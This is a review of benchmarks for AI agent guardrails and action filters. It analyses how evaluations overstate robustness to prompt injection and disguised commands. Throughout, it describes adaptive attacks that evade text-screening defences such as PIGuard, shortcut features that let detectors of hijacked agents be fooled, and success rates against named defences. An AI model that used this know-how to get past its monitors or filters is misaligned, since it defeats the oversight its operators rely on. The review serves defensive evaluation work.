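Naik and colleagues count a task as correct if the agent makes the expected tool calls and gives an accurate answer. The best agent got about 75% of tasks right. Their guardrails check each call before it runs and send any objections to the agent, which can retry twice. Without guardrails, an agent using Claude Opus 4.5 failed 151 tasks. With them, it completed 30 of those 151 but failed two of the 429 it had completed without them.

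The researchers report a 19.9% recovery rate and a 0.5% false positive rate, but neither measures harm, since a typical failure is creating a calendar event without checking for conflicts. The false positive rate also excludes harmless calls that the guardrails stopped if the agent still completed the task, so it may greatly understate how often they interfered.

In 182 of the tasks (31%), the tools returned altered responses. Some lacked data or reported an error, and others contained planted instructions. Only the planted instructions are an attack, and they change what the agent reads. The agent still writes the tool call itself, and nobody disguises that call before it reaches the guardrail.

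One language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, generated the tasks, scored the results and powered the guardrails. If the model is wrong about how a tool works, the same error may appear in all three roles. Two people had to approve every task, which reduces this risk. The model's scoring matched human judgement in 56 of 60 sampled cases. At that error rate, it would score about 39 of the 580 tasks incorrectly. That is more than the guardrails' net gain of 28, although many of the errors would affect both runs equally.

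Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on DTap, a benchmark of attacks that try to make agents misuse their tools. LeanGuard reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. For indirect attacks, which hide instructions in material the agent reads, the rate fell from 22.3% to 3.8%. But agents also completed 12.5% of harmless tasks with LeanGuard, down from 53.1%.

The completion rate for harmless tasks fell sharply because the researchers let the agents read data but not change it, so LeanGuard blocked harmless changes along with harmful ones. The rate stayed the same in the telecom tasks, where the harmless tasks required no changes.

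LeanGuard also blocks any tool whose effects it can't model, such as a general command line. Calls to such tools made up 13% of those it stopped on DTap. Blocking the whole tool should resist disguised commands well, because the filter never has to interpret them. The 5.9% figure can't confirm this, because it also depends on how often the agents obeyed the attacker.

Some benchmarks judge a task only after it has ended. *ATBench* (2026) labels each complete record safe or unsafe but doesn't label individual steps. The version in *AgentDoG* (2026) has 500 records, half of them unsafe, and averages about nine turns per record. A guard can classify such a record correctly by noticing damage that has already happened, which an action filter can't do.

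*ToolSafe* (2026) instead evaluates each call before it runs. Labelled data of this kind used to be hard to find. Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* explains that tests of tool use usually measure whether an agent completed its task, so the team had to look for substitute datasets.

### Scores for planted faults

Sigdel and Baral replayed recorded sequences of tool calls and turned 20% of the eligible calls into misuse, so the right answers are known without a human labeller. But the misuse comes from a short fixed list. The paper's example policy bans the same three destructive commands that its example injector inserts, so a filter that passes has recognised commands its author already had in mind.

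Even so, the strictest policy blocked only 68% of the unsafe calls, and its lead over the next strictest was not statistically significant. The injector also produces calls with arguments of the wrong type. A format check should stop these, yet the policy that only checked formats scored zero. Either malformed calls don't count as unsafe in this score, or the check failed.

Chen and colleagues collected successful runs by five models and edited one step in each. Code makes the structural change, although a language model may write the inserted text. Only the edit makes the record unsafe, whereas an input mutant keeps the effect of an existing attack. The fault is often obvious, such as a password-like key in a request for a weather forecast.

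Only five of the 12 kinds of fault are planted instructions or leaks of private data. The rest are mostly errors, such as an invented argument or an outdated version of a tool. These errors may matter to a developer, but a filter that allows them hasn't necessarily allowed any harm.

The researchers tested 13 general-purpose models and seven specialised guardrails. When asked only whether a record was safe, many general models flagged almost everything. Qwen3-1.7B flagged 99% of the unsafe records and all the harmless ones. By contrast, Llama Guard, a specialised model, passed 98% of the harmless records, but its scores on the 12 kinds of fault average only 14%. The paper gives 19%, apparently because its average for unsafe records also includes the harmless ones.

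The form of the question had a large effect on false alarms. Qwen3-14B wrongly flagged 86% of harmless records when asked for a yes-or-no answer, but 16% when asked to choose between "harmless" and four named types of risk. The share of faults it caught fell slightly, from 88% to 83%. Someone comparing guardrails from different papers could easily mistake the effect of a different prompt for a difference in quality.

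### Does resistance to jailbreaks predict performance on tool calls?

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to do something it would normally refuse to do. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.05 between how well models resist jailbreaks and how well they judge tool calls. The ability to judge tool calls correlated more strongly with scores on a coding test (0.63) and on a test of whether models describe structured data without inventing facts (about 0.8).

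They conclude that the main obstacle is reading structured data, since a model has to understand a nested record of calls before it can notice a danger. That is plausible, but the sample is small. If the calculation covers the 13 general-purpose models, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.05 runs from about −0.5 to 0.6, so a moderate relationship is still possible. The jailbreak test also measures whether a model itself complies with a harmful request, which is a different task from judging another model's actions. A good jailbreak score therefore cannot replace testing a filter on tool calls.

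Li and colleagues tested commercial guardrails entirely on text prompts, although their paper is about the security of agents:

| Product | Harmful prompts blocked (of 852) | Harmless prompts allowed (of 166) |
|---|---|---|
| DKnownAI Guard | 822 (96.5%) | 150 (90.4%) |
| Lakera Guard | 812 (95.3%) | 145 (87.3%) |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 743 (87.2%) | 149 (89.8%) |
| Azure Content Safety | 715 (83.9%) | 142 (85.5%) |

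The winner appears to be the researchers' own product, and they call the other three "competing products". They took all the prompts from public collections of harmful prompts and, after reviewing them, relabelled 166 as harmless. Their product came first on harmless prompts by a single prompt, allowing 150 to the AWS product's 149. The products also had different blocking thresholds, and changing them could change the ranking. A prompt counted as blocked by Azure's product at any severity above zero, but by Lakera's only at high confidence.

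Some of the harmful requests are disguised, because some of the source collections contain jailbreaks. But a filter that detects a disguised request may still miss a disguised action. Results can differ between text and tool calls. For example, in Chen and colleagues' test with definitions of the risks, the AWS product caught 87% to 100% of planted instructions but only 33% to 44% of leaks of private data, apparently on about 25 records of each kind.

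### Disguised commands in AgentTrust

Yang's benchmark comes closest to measuring evasion, because it scores disguised commands separately. AgentTrust tries to undo nine common kinds of disguise, then applies its 170 rules to both the original command and the versions it recovers. It uses the most severe verdict, so undoing a disguise never makes the result more lenient.

The first test set has 300 calls. According to the labels, a filter should block 129, allow 133 and allow 38 with a warning. Yang designed the harmful calls to resemble harmless ones, so that a filter can't succeed by looking for a single word. The second set has 630 calls, with 344 to block, 188 to allow and 98 to allow with a warning. AgentTrust's *verdict accuracy*, the share of calls that receive exactly the labelled verdict, was 95.0% on the first set and 96.7% on the second.

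Yang also compared AgentTrust's error rates with those of three simpler filters and of a system that combines AgentTrust's rules with a language model, DeepSeek-V3. A dangerous call counts as missed if it runs, even with a warning.

| Filter | Missed, 300 set | False positives, 300 set | Missed, 630 set | False positives, 630 set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of 50 patterns | 88.4% | 0% | 85.2% | 0% |
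| NeMo Guardrails | 0% | 96.2% | 0% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 2.3% | 7.5% | 1.7% | 3.2% |
| AgentTrust, rules only | 5.4% | 2.3% | 6.4% | 2.1% |
| AgentTrust with DeepSeek-V3 | 0.8% | 9.0% | 0.3% | 4.8% |

The list of 50 patterns missed most dangerous calls, probably because most of the dangerous operations weren't on the list in any form. Disguise can't be the main reason, since the 300 set contains few disguised commands and the list did slightly better on the 630 set, which contains many more. NeMo Guardrails, which Yang adapted from a tool for moderating chatbots, stopped almost every call, so it missed no dangerous ones.

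Adding the language model to AgentTrust's rules reduced misses on the 300 set from 7 calls to 1, but raised false positives from 3 to 12. Verdict accuracy fell from 95.0% to 88.0%. Yang attributes the fall to both sets containing more harmless calls than dangerous ones, but the 630 set has nearly twice as many dangerous calls as harmless ones, and accuracy fell there too.

The counts suggest a different explanation. On the 630 set, misses and false positives together fell from 26 to 10, while all other wrong verdicts rose from about three to about 50. These include blocking a call that only deserved a warning and referring a call labeled "block" to a reviewer. Verdict accuracy gives these errors the same weight as letting a destructive command run, so it makes the combined filter look worse than it is for someone mainly concerned with evasion.

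#### How many disguised commands?

Yang reports that AgentTrust was about 93% accurate on disguised commands, and writes in the text that there were about 95 of them. But the five batches in Yang's table add up to 120 commands, and the batch scores imply that AgentTrust gave the right verdict on 115 of them, or 96%.

Neither percentage can be converted directly into an evasion rate, because some of the disguised commands are harmless. In one batch of 30 disguised commands, only 19 are dangerous. AgentTrust got all 30 right, but catching all 19 dangerous commands is still compatible with a true miss rate of up to 15%. Yang also doesn't mention anyone running the commands, so some of the disguised ones may not work.

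Yang's experiments with parts of the filter switched off are more informative and amount to a small mutation test. Removing the step that undoes disguises raised misses on the 630 set from 22 to 54. It changed nothing on the 300 set, so testing with that set alone would not have revealed that the step was missing.

The defence caught 32 more dangerous calls, only about a quarter to a third of the number of disguised commands. Yang attributes all the performance on disguised commands to this step, but the rules apparently classified most of them correctly without it. A command can look disguised to a person and still contain the text that a rule matches.

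Neither set detected the removal of the part that looks for harmful sequences of calls. Yang clears the filter's history before each test call, so that part never receives a sequence. Yang acknowledges this gap and plans a benchmark of multi-step attacks.

#### Rules added after the test

Yang wrote the 630 set after freezing the rules of an earlier version of the filter. When a case exposed a missing rule, Yang added the rule, kept the case and scored the repaired filter on the same set. Yang discloses this and doesn't present the 96.7% as a result on unseen cases.

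The warehouse could get a perfect score in the same way. Suppose it tests its one-name blocklist on all three names of Depot 7, finds that two are missing and adds them. A second test with the same names would give an evasion rate of zero, but a fourth name would still get through. Reusing a test set after repairs inflates the score. The score from before the repairs would better predict how the filter handles new commands, but Yang doesn't report it. The number of added rules is also unclear, because the paper lists 170 rules for both the frozen version and the tested one.

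The 300 set isn't independent of the filter either, because Yang used it during development. Accuracy on this set was 44.3% with 22 rules, 94.0% with 68, and only three points higher with 170. Four of the added rules match the made-up website names in the test attacks, and they account for two of those three points. Yang rightly excludes them from the main result of 95.0%.

Yang also gives two accuracy figures for the 630 set, 96.7% in one table and 95.4% in another. The same four rules might explain the difference, but Yang doesn't say so.

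Yang labelled the 300 set alone, using written criteria such as whether an action is reversible and whether it involves passwords or keys. The paper recommends having a second person check the labels but reports no such check. Disputed labels matter most for the smallest error rates. The combined filter's 0.8% comes from a single missed call, so changing one label could double it or reduce it to zero.

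### Error rates from filters in use

Vendors can test their filters on actions that real agents have taken. Anthropic tested its two-pass classifier on 52 such actions, all of them dangerous. The sample is small, but none of the actions were invented for a test. Presumably few were deliberately disguised, so they are better evidence about agents' mistakes than about attackers.

Benchmarks also have a very different mix of calls from real use. Suppose one call in 1,000 is dangerous. At Anthropic's error rates (17% of dangerous calls missed, 0.4% of harmless ones blocked), the classifier would block 83 of the 100 dangerous calls in every 100,000, along with about 400 harmless ones, so only about one block in six would be justified. On a set with the proportions of Yang's 630 calls, where dangerous calls outnumber harmless ones, nearly every block would be justified. A benchmark with that mix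 can give useful error rates, but it is a poor guide to how often users will see a mistaken block.

Yang counts a dangerous call as caught if the filter refers it to a person for review. But the paid testers in Anthropic's later study approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown, so a low miss rate that depends on referrals may not prevent much harm.

### Which benchmarks measure evasion resistance?

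Of the six benchmarks, only Yang's set of 630 cases clearly tests whether a filter recognises rewritten harmful calls. But the cases were fixed in advance, the filter's author had already used them to repair the filter, and the paper gives no separate miss rate for commands that are both dangerous and disguised. Many of Anthropic's synthetic attempts to send data out of the company were also disguised, but the 5.7% miss rate combines them with plain ones.

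Sigdel and Baral's planted misuse cases and most of Yang's 300 set test whether guardrails recognize plainly written harm. Chen and colleagues test whether guardrails recognize plainly written planted instructions and leaks, as well as ordinary errors in tool use. Li and colleagues test recognition of harmful prompts, some of them disguised, but don't test actions. Naik and colleagues mainly measure whether guardrails help agents finish their work. Sankar and colleagues' attack results depend on the agent as well as the filter.

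## Why do evaluations overstate robustness?

Published tests often make a filter look harder to evade than it would be in use. The main causes are attacks that never adapt, tests that share the filter's blind spots, averaged results, unreported false alarms, and differences between the tested and deployed filters.

### Attacks that never adapt

A *static test* uses a fixed set of cases written without regard to the filter. A filter can pass it by recognising features that those cases happen to share. Attackers whose first attempt fails will change the attempt, which a static test never does. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations and found that only one included adaptive attackers.

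Most comparisons of static and adaptive attacks on agents concern *indirect prompt injection*, which succeeds if an agent follows instructions an attacker planted in material it reads. Some defences screen that material, some train the model to ignore planted instructions, and others restrict tool calls, as an action filter does. The success rates depend on the agent as well as the defence, so they aren't evasion rates.

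*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang et al., 2026) compares the most successful static attack on each defence with the most successful adaptive one. With one of the two agent models tested, the average attack success rate rose from 21.7% for static attacks to 41.8% for adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time against defences with low static rates.

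However, the researchers ran static attacks on 420 cases and adaptive attacks on only 40, because each adaptive attack needs many attempts. They chose the 40 from cases in which a fixed attack had already succeeded against the undefended model. Static attacks would probably also do better on such cases, so this selection may explain some of the rise. The sample is also small, so the 50.0% rate (20 successes in 40) has a wide interval, from 34% to 66%.

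The same study contains a fairer comparison, because the researchers also attacked the model without a defence. These are the average success rates over all attacks of each kind, again for one model:

| Defence | Static attacks (420 cases) | Adaptive attacks (40 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| RETA | 2.9% | 2.9% |

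PIGuard, which screens text, stopped nine in ten of the static attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but it made no difference against adaptive attacks. The choice of cases can't explain this, because the undefended model was tested on the same 40 cases. If anything, the selection should have made PIGuard look better, since it leaned towards cases where the undefended model was weak. RETA, which didn't get worse under adaptive attacks, is the researchers' own defence.

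Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, avoided the problem by using the same 389 cases for both kinds of attack. Their search had six rounds per target and learned only how many of its attempts had succeeded. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the results included:

| Defence | What it controls | Static | Adaptive | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
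| PIGuard | text the agent reads | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| DataFilter | text the agent reads | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| ProtectAI | text the agent reads | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| DRIFT | the agent's actions | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| Progent | the agent's actions | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| ROPE | the agent's actions | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL | the agent's actions | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

Some adaptive rates are lower than the static ones because Ma and colleagues required the search to produce a new attack. A real attacker could reuse an old one if it worked better, so the higher of the two rates is the better guide.

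A weak defence can also look strong because the agent itself resists attacks. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agent and no defence, the static attack succeeded in only 0.3% of cases.

The remedy is to run static and adaptive attacks on the same cases, with and without the defence, and to state how many attempts the search was allowed. Failed searches also need careful reporting. *RAISED* (2026) tested a defence that trains the model, using an adaptive search that found no successful attack in most configurations. The paper does not treat this as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to fixed attacks.

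### Do fixed rules leave less to adapt to?

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reviews defences that control an agent's actions from outside the model, and warns that the best-known results come from fixed attacks. Progent's developers reported that attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another. CaMeL's developers reported no successful attacks of the kind it was designed to stop.

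The body of the review corrects its abstract's stronger claim that all these defences have had only static tests. Progent's developers ran adaptive attacks against the language model that updates its policy, and reported success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2%. CaMeL's developers showed two ways their own system could leak information. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the field lacks an independent adaptive test that applies the same standard to all these systems.

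The concern that evaluations overstate robustness comes from tests of defences inside the model. Nasr and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on twelve of these defences and got success rates above 90% against most, although the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero. But as Ma and colleagues point out, that study included no defence that restricts the agent's actions, so it is weak evidence about action filters.

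There is a good argument that filters with fixed rules should do better. Sankar and colleagues' filter, for example, allows a call only if at least one permission applies, every requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and the rules run without an error. More persuasive text may convince the agent to propose a forbidden call, but it doesn't change the filter's decision. An attacker would have to cause harm through permitted calls, corrupt the information the rules use, or bypass the filter.

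Ma and colleagues' results mostly fit this argument. Their search made little difference to the attack success rate against Progent, ROPE and CaMeL, but more than doubled it against DRIFT, which relies on a language model's judgement while the agent runs. Progent also uses a language model, to update its policy, but a separate rule-based check enforces it.

Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent themselves, using a small open model as the agent. Progent reduced the average success rate of a standard attack from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. They acknowledge that the adaptive attack may have been weak, because the changes meant to get past Progent probably also made the agent less likely to obey it. They tried one handwritten attack template and didn't optimise it. They also work for a company that builds its products on this kind of defence.

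The average combines different results from the only two applications where attacks ever succeeded. The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one in the messaging application but better in the banking application, where the success rate rose from 1.9% to 3.7% (4 and 8 successes in 216 trials each). That rise could easily be chance, but the results are still a poor basis for saying that adaptation doesn't help.

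A stronger test would give the attacker full knowledge of the policy and enough attempts to optimise against it. Narisetty and colleagues propose a protocol that includes attempts to influence the labels that mark information as trusted, obtain a user's approval, and exploit information leaks. It also measures how many tasks the agent still completes and how often it asks for approval. If the attacker's success rate stayed near zero, this would be good evidence for the argument. A tester evaluating an action filter should also send it forbidden calls directly.

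Fixed rules can be wrong. *Agenra* (2026), which describes a formally verified core for authorising tool calls, gives the example of a compromised directory that returns the wrong address while the filter correctly follows its lookup rule. *ToolGuardian* (2026) warns that "determinism is not the same as correctness" and recommends mutation tests, rule coverage and scenarios written by independent people.

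### Tests that share the filter's blind spots

Suppose the same person writes a warehouse's blocklist and the grammar used to test it. If they don't know that drivers call Depot 7 "the Annex", both the blocklist and the grammar lack this name, and the filter gets a perfect score. An adaptive search over the same grammar would miss the gap too.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) lists four systems that enforce rules on agents and says that each was proposed together with its own benchmark. That claim seems too strong for Progent, one of the four, whose best-known results come from benchmarks that other researchers built. But the general concern is reasonable, because developers who design both the filter and the test can easily make the same assumptions in each.

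Sharing data can have an even larger effect than sharing an author. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors to recognise hijacked agents from records of their tool calls. These detectors aren't action filters, because they examine sessions after they end, but classifiers used as filters could learn the same shortcuts. The researchers measured performance by *AUC*, the chance that a detector scores a random attack higher than a random harmless session. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

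A detector that used only the words in each record scored 0.999 on AgentDrift, the synthetic benchmark that supplied its training data, but 0.520 on AgentDojo, barely better than guessing. Every other detector trained on AgentDrift scored between 0.47 and 0.52 on AgentDojo. Detection on AgentDojo was learnable, since the same kinds of detector scored between 0.74 and 0.996 when the researchers trained them on some AgentDojo tasks and tested them on others.

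AgentDrift and AgentDojo both contained text that distinguished attacked sessions from harmless ones but had little to do with hijacking. In AgentDrift's training data, the text "2026" appeared in 74% of harmless sessions but only 5% of attacked ones. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed strings appeared in 99.6% of hijacked sessions and in none of the harmless ones. Searching for those strings alone gave an AUC of 0.998, but an attacker who worded the instructions differently would defeat that search.

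A language-model monitor that the researchers hadn't trained on either benchmark scored about 0.93 on AgentDojo. This score might be slightly too high, because the monitor's developers had evaluated it on AgentDojo and may have refined its instructions there. The researchers ran the monitor with two models, one of which came from the same family as the model that generated AgentDrift. That version had a larger advantage over the other on AgentDrift than on AgentDojo, so the shared family may have raised its AgentDrift score.

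*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) measured a similar effect in classifiers of malicious prompts, using 18 data sets. Ordinary cross-validation, which mixes all the data sets before splitting them into training and test cases, gave AUCs 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points higher than testing on a data set the classifier had not seen. A separate classifier could identify which data set a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy, so the prompts contained plenty of clues to their source that the malicious-prompt classifiers could have learned.

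Repeated use of a test can create the same dependence even if the test's author had nothing to do with the filter. Yang, for example, added rules to AgentTrust after failures on a test set, then scored the result on the same set. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) automated this cycle in *Evolution Under Fire*. They had a language model repeatedly rewrite the software around an agent, ran each promising version on a benchmark, and used the results to guide further changes. Attack success fell from 50.4% to 3.0%.

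Wang and colleagues recognised that a defence tuned against one family of attacks may work only on that benchmark. In some runs, they automatically rejected any version that contained benchmark names or copied attack text, and they audited the selected versions from earlier runs. These checks should catch memorisation, but not subtler tuning. They also measured the 3.0% on the same 560 cases they used to guide the search, so some of the improvement may not carry over to new attacks.

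They also searched for new attacks against versions that had done well. Of these, 82 succeeded without disrupting the user's task. When the researchers replayed those 82 against four versions, 43 worked against all four, so the weaknesses were not specific to one version.

Holding back entire kinds of attack gives a better test than holding back random cases. *Defense-as-Skill* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tuned a guard on four families of risk, then tested it on new cases from those families and on two families not used for tuning. Attack success fell from 48.2% to 10.4% in the familiar families (a reduction of about 78%) and from 60.6% to 11.5% in the new ones (about 81%), so the guard did just as well on the new families.

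The attacks still share an origin, because the researchers generated all of them with the same procedure, starting from 15 tasks. A different author might produce attacks that the guard handles badly. A tester with enough resources should hold back a family of attacks, a source of data and a set of tools for testing. Otherwise, the most useful single step is probably to have someone who hasn't read the filter's rules write some of the test calls.

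### Averages that hide a weak category

Suppose the warehouse tests a new filter on 1,000 forbidden calls, most of which use the depot's official name:

| How the call identifies Depot 7 | Test calls | Allowed | Evasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official name | 700 | 0 | 0% |
| Another name in the database | 250 | 5 | 2% |
| A description of its location | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| All calls | 1,000 | 45 | 4.5% |

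The overall rate of 4.5% is correct for this mix of calls, but an attacker would use descriptions and usually succeed. A second filter that allowed 6% of the calls in every category would have a worse average but be much harder to evade. Adding more calls with the official name would improve the first filter's average without changing the filter, so the result again depends on the generator.

Ma and colleagues found a difference of this kind when they grouped their results by how much the user's request left open. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the adaptive attack succeeded against PIGuard in 28.0% of all cases. It succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the user had specified the action and all its details, and in 54.2% of cases where the user had left the choice of action to the material the agent read. Against ProtectAI, the rates for these two groups were 3.9% and 45.8%.

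The open-ended requests made up only 24 of the 389 cases, so they had little influence on the overall rate. Because they came from just four user tasks, the 54.2% is a rough estimate. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE showed no such weakness, with success rates of at most 11% for every kind of request.

Averaging over attacks also overstates robustness. Six adaptive attacks on the defence proposed by He and colleagues succeeded in 2.9% of cases on average, but the strongest succeeded in 7.5%. An attacker who knew which attack was strongest could use it every time. An attacker who could try all six on each case would succeed even more often, unless the other five succeeded only where the strongest did.

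Including categories in which no attack works can also lower the average attack success rate. In Narisetty and colleagues' test, no attack succeeded in the office application, even without a defence. Excluding that application raises the average from 25.8% to 38.7% without a defence, and from 4.2% to 6.4% with Progent. Progent still reduces attack success by about the same proportion, but the absolute risk is about 50% higher.

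A report should give the number of cases and the evasion rate for each category, and name the worst one. The tester should choose the categories before seeing the results, because some small category will usually look bad by chance. If a filter's true evasion rate is 5% in each of 20 categories, and each category is tested with 20 independent calls, there is a 79% chance that at least one category will show a rate of 15% or more. Retesting the worst category with new calls would show whether the weakness is real.

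### Unreported false alarms

A filter that blocks everything has an evasion rate of zero, so readers can't tell it from a good filter if a study reports results only for attacks.

A defense can look perfect when only the attack success rate is reported, even if the agent can no longer complete ordinary tasks. In Wang and colleagues' comparison on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, CaMeL stopped all 560 attacks with both agent models, but the agents completed none of the 60 ordinary tasks. This result doesn't represent CaMeL fairly, because CaMeL needs detailed policies for each application. Ma and colleagues left it out of their own AgentDyn tests for that reason.

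*StepShield* (2026) compares ways of detecting agents that have gone wrong. A pattern-based guard caught 86% of the harmful cases and a language-model judge caught 95.4%, so the two look fairly close on detection rate alone. But the guard also flagged 78% of the harmless cases, compared with 5.6% for the judge.

#### The base-rate argument

When harmful calls are rare, most alarms can be false even at a low false positive rate, as with Anthropic's classifier. Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 2000, and Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that people still don't appreciate how low the rate needs to be. If a share π of calls is harmful, and a filter blocks a share d of harmful calls and a share f of harmless ones, the share of its alarms that are real is

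πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

Suppose 1 call in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter blocks 95% of harmful calls and 2% of harmless ones. In a million calls, 100 are harmful and the filter blocks 95 of them. It also blocks 19,998 of the 999,900 harmless calls. Only 95 of the 20,093 blocked calls are harmful, or about 1 in 200.

Better detection would hardly help. Even if the filter caught all 100 harmful calls, only about 1 alarm in 200 would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the filter could block no more than about 1 in 10,500 harmless calls.

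A balanced test set hides how many of a detector's alarms would be false when attacks are rare. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets, and no study varied the share. One of the researchers' own detectors had a respectable AUC of 0.879. If 2% of sessions were attacks, only 7.6% of its alarms would be real, or about 12 false alarms for every true one. If 0.1% of sessions were attacks, only 0.4% of its alarms would be real.

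The choice of harmless sessions mattered too. At the same 2% attack rate, 11.7% of the alarms would be real attacks if all the harmless sessions were ordinary, but only 3.9% if they all resembled attacks. Papers that report a false positive rate should therefore describe the harmless sessions they tested.

*StepShield* includes such a calculation for its test set, where 8.1% of cases were harmful, a base rate the paper calls realistic. About 60% of the judge's alarms were real, compared with 9% of the pattern-based guard's. If only 1 case in 10,000 were harmful, about 1 in 590 of the judge's alarms would be real, so even the judge might be unusable.

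*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious commands that, once trained, produced far more false positives than expected. The paper traces the problem to the base rate, but still favors extra false alarms over missed attacks, provided that analysts are available to check them. That may be sensible for a detector that only raises alerts, but a false alarm from an action filter interrupts someone's work.

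False alarms can also make a filter easier to evade later. If the warehouse's filter blocks 2% of ordinary shipments, the manager will probably relax it or switch off the rules that cause the false alarms. The original evasion rate then no longer applies to the filter in use. A useful evaluation reports evasions and false positives at the same settings, and shows how many alarms would be real at several plausible base rates.

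### The deployed filter is a different one

A filter's behaviour depends on its rules, its threshold, the model behind it, the instructions to that model, and the tools it covers. Developers can change any of these between the test and deployment, often without thinking of it as changing the filter.

Abbasi and colleagues ran the same monitor, with the same instructions, on two language models. It wrongly flagged 17.3% of the harmless AgentDojo sessions with one model and 3.8% with the other, but caught about the same share of attacks with both (90.0% and 88.3%). They note that the monitor's developer deploys it with different models and another protective layer, and runs it during each session instead of afterward.

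Wang and colleagues found a much larger difference for Progent. With Progent in place, 66 of 560 AgentDyn attacks succeeded against GPT-4o-mini, but 510 succeeded against a model from the Qwen family. Without Progent, only 180 succeeded against the Qwen model. Progent was probably set up badly for that model, since it made the agent almost three times as vulnerable, and a company could make the same mistake when it changes models.

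Detectors can also do worse on tools that were not in their training data. Abbasi and colleagues simulated new tools by hiding tool names from their trained detectors. With every name hidden, the share of harmless sessions that one detector wrongly flagged rose from 4.5% to 73.7%, and its AUC fell from 0.936 to 0.674. A simpler detector that ignored tool names stayed at 0.830, so it was worse than the first detector in the original test but better when the names were hidden.

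The researchers largely prevented this by hiding some tool names during training. The false positive rate then stayed between 5.3% and 7.0% however many names they hid in the test. They recommend that studies report how many of the tools in the test also appeared in training.

A guard's measured robustness may also depend on something outside the guard. In *Defense-as-Skill*, the guard is a set of instructions that the agent loads but may not consult unprompted, so the researchers told the agent to call the guard before acting. They argue that a real deployment would include this instruction. That is fair, but the measured success rates don't apply to a company that installs the guard without the instruction.

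The remedy is mostly to record every version and setting. The tester should also test the filter through the same path that real calls take, and repeat a small set of tests after each change. The set should include forbidden calls, to catch a filter left in a mode that only logs violations, and permitted calls, to catch one that blocks everything.

### Tests that understate robustness

Some tests make filters look weaker than they are. The simplest cause is a broken attack that the filter allows and the tester counts as an evasion. The choice of cases can also have this effect. The 40 cases used by He and colleagues were a reasonable way to put pressure on defences, but taking the 50.0% as the success rate for ordinary tasks would probably be too pessimistic. With so few cases, the strongest of several attacks also owes some of its success to luck, so reporting only that attack overstates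 how well it works.

A competing defence can do badly because the testers configured it badly, which may be why 510 attacks succeeded against Progent. Researchers who compare their own defence with others have spent far more time adjusting theirs, so it would help if they invited the other defences' developers to check the set-up.

Tests may also give the attacker unrealistic access. Nasr and colleagues' attacks used human experts and information such as the defence's internal scores. Ma and colleagues argue that success under these conditions shows that someone could break a defence in principle, but not how easily an outsider could do it. A company whose filter returns only "blocked" or "allowed" faces a weaker attacker, at least until the filter's details leak.

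More information doesn't always produce a stronger attack, though. When Ma and colleagues gave their search PIGuard's internal scores and the reason for each failure, the search's success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The search apparently optimised for getting past the defence and produced attacks the agent was less likely to follow.

A test with unlimited queries also ignores any limit on attempts in deployment. If each attempt to evade the warehouse's filter has an independent 1% chance of success, but the warehouse suspends the agent after five blocked calls, the attacker has only about a 5% chance of succeeding before the suspension.

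Estimating the success rate of many attempts from that of one can also be misleading. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's results for prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rate after a hundred would have been over 99%. These figures measure the resistance of a model rather than a filter, but attempts against a filter can also be correlated.

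Testers can avoid much of this overstatement by measuring the attacker's success at several budgets and stating what the attacker knew. Ma and colleagues did so for PIGuard. Their search succeeded in 26.0% of cases after two rounds, 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve, so a strict limit on attempts would have helped less here than in the warehouse example.
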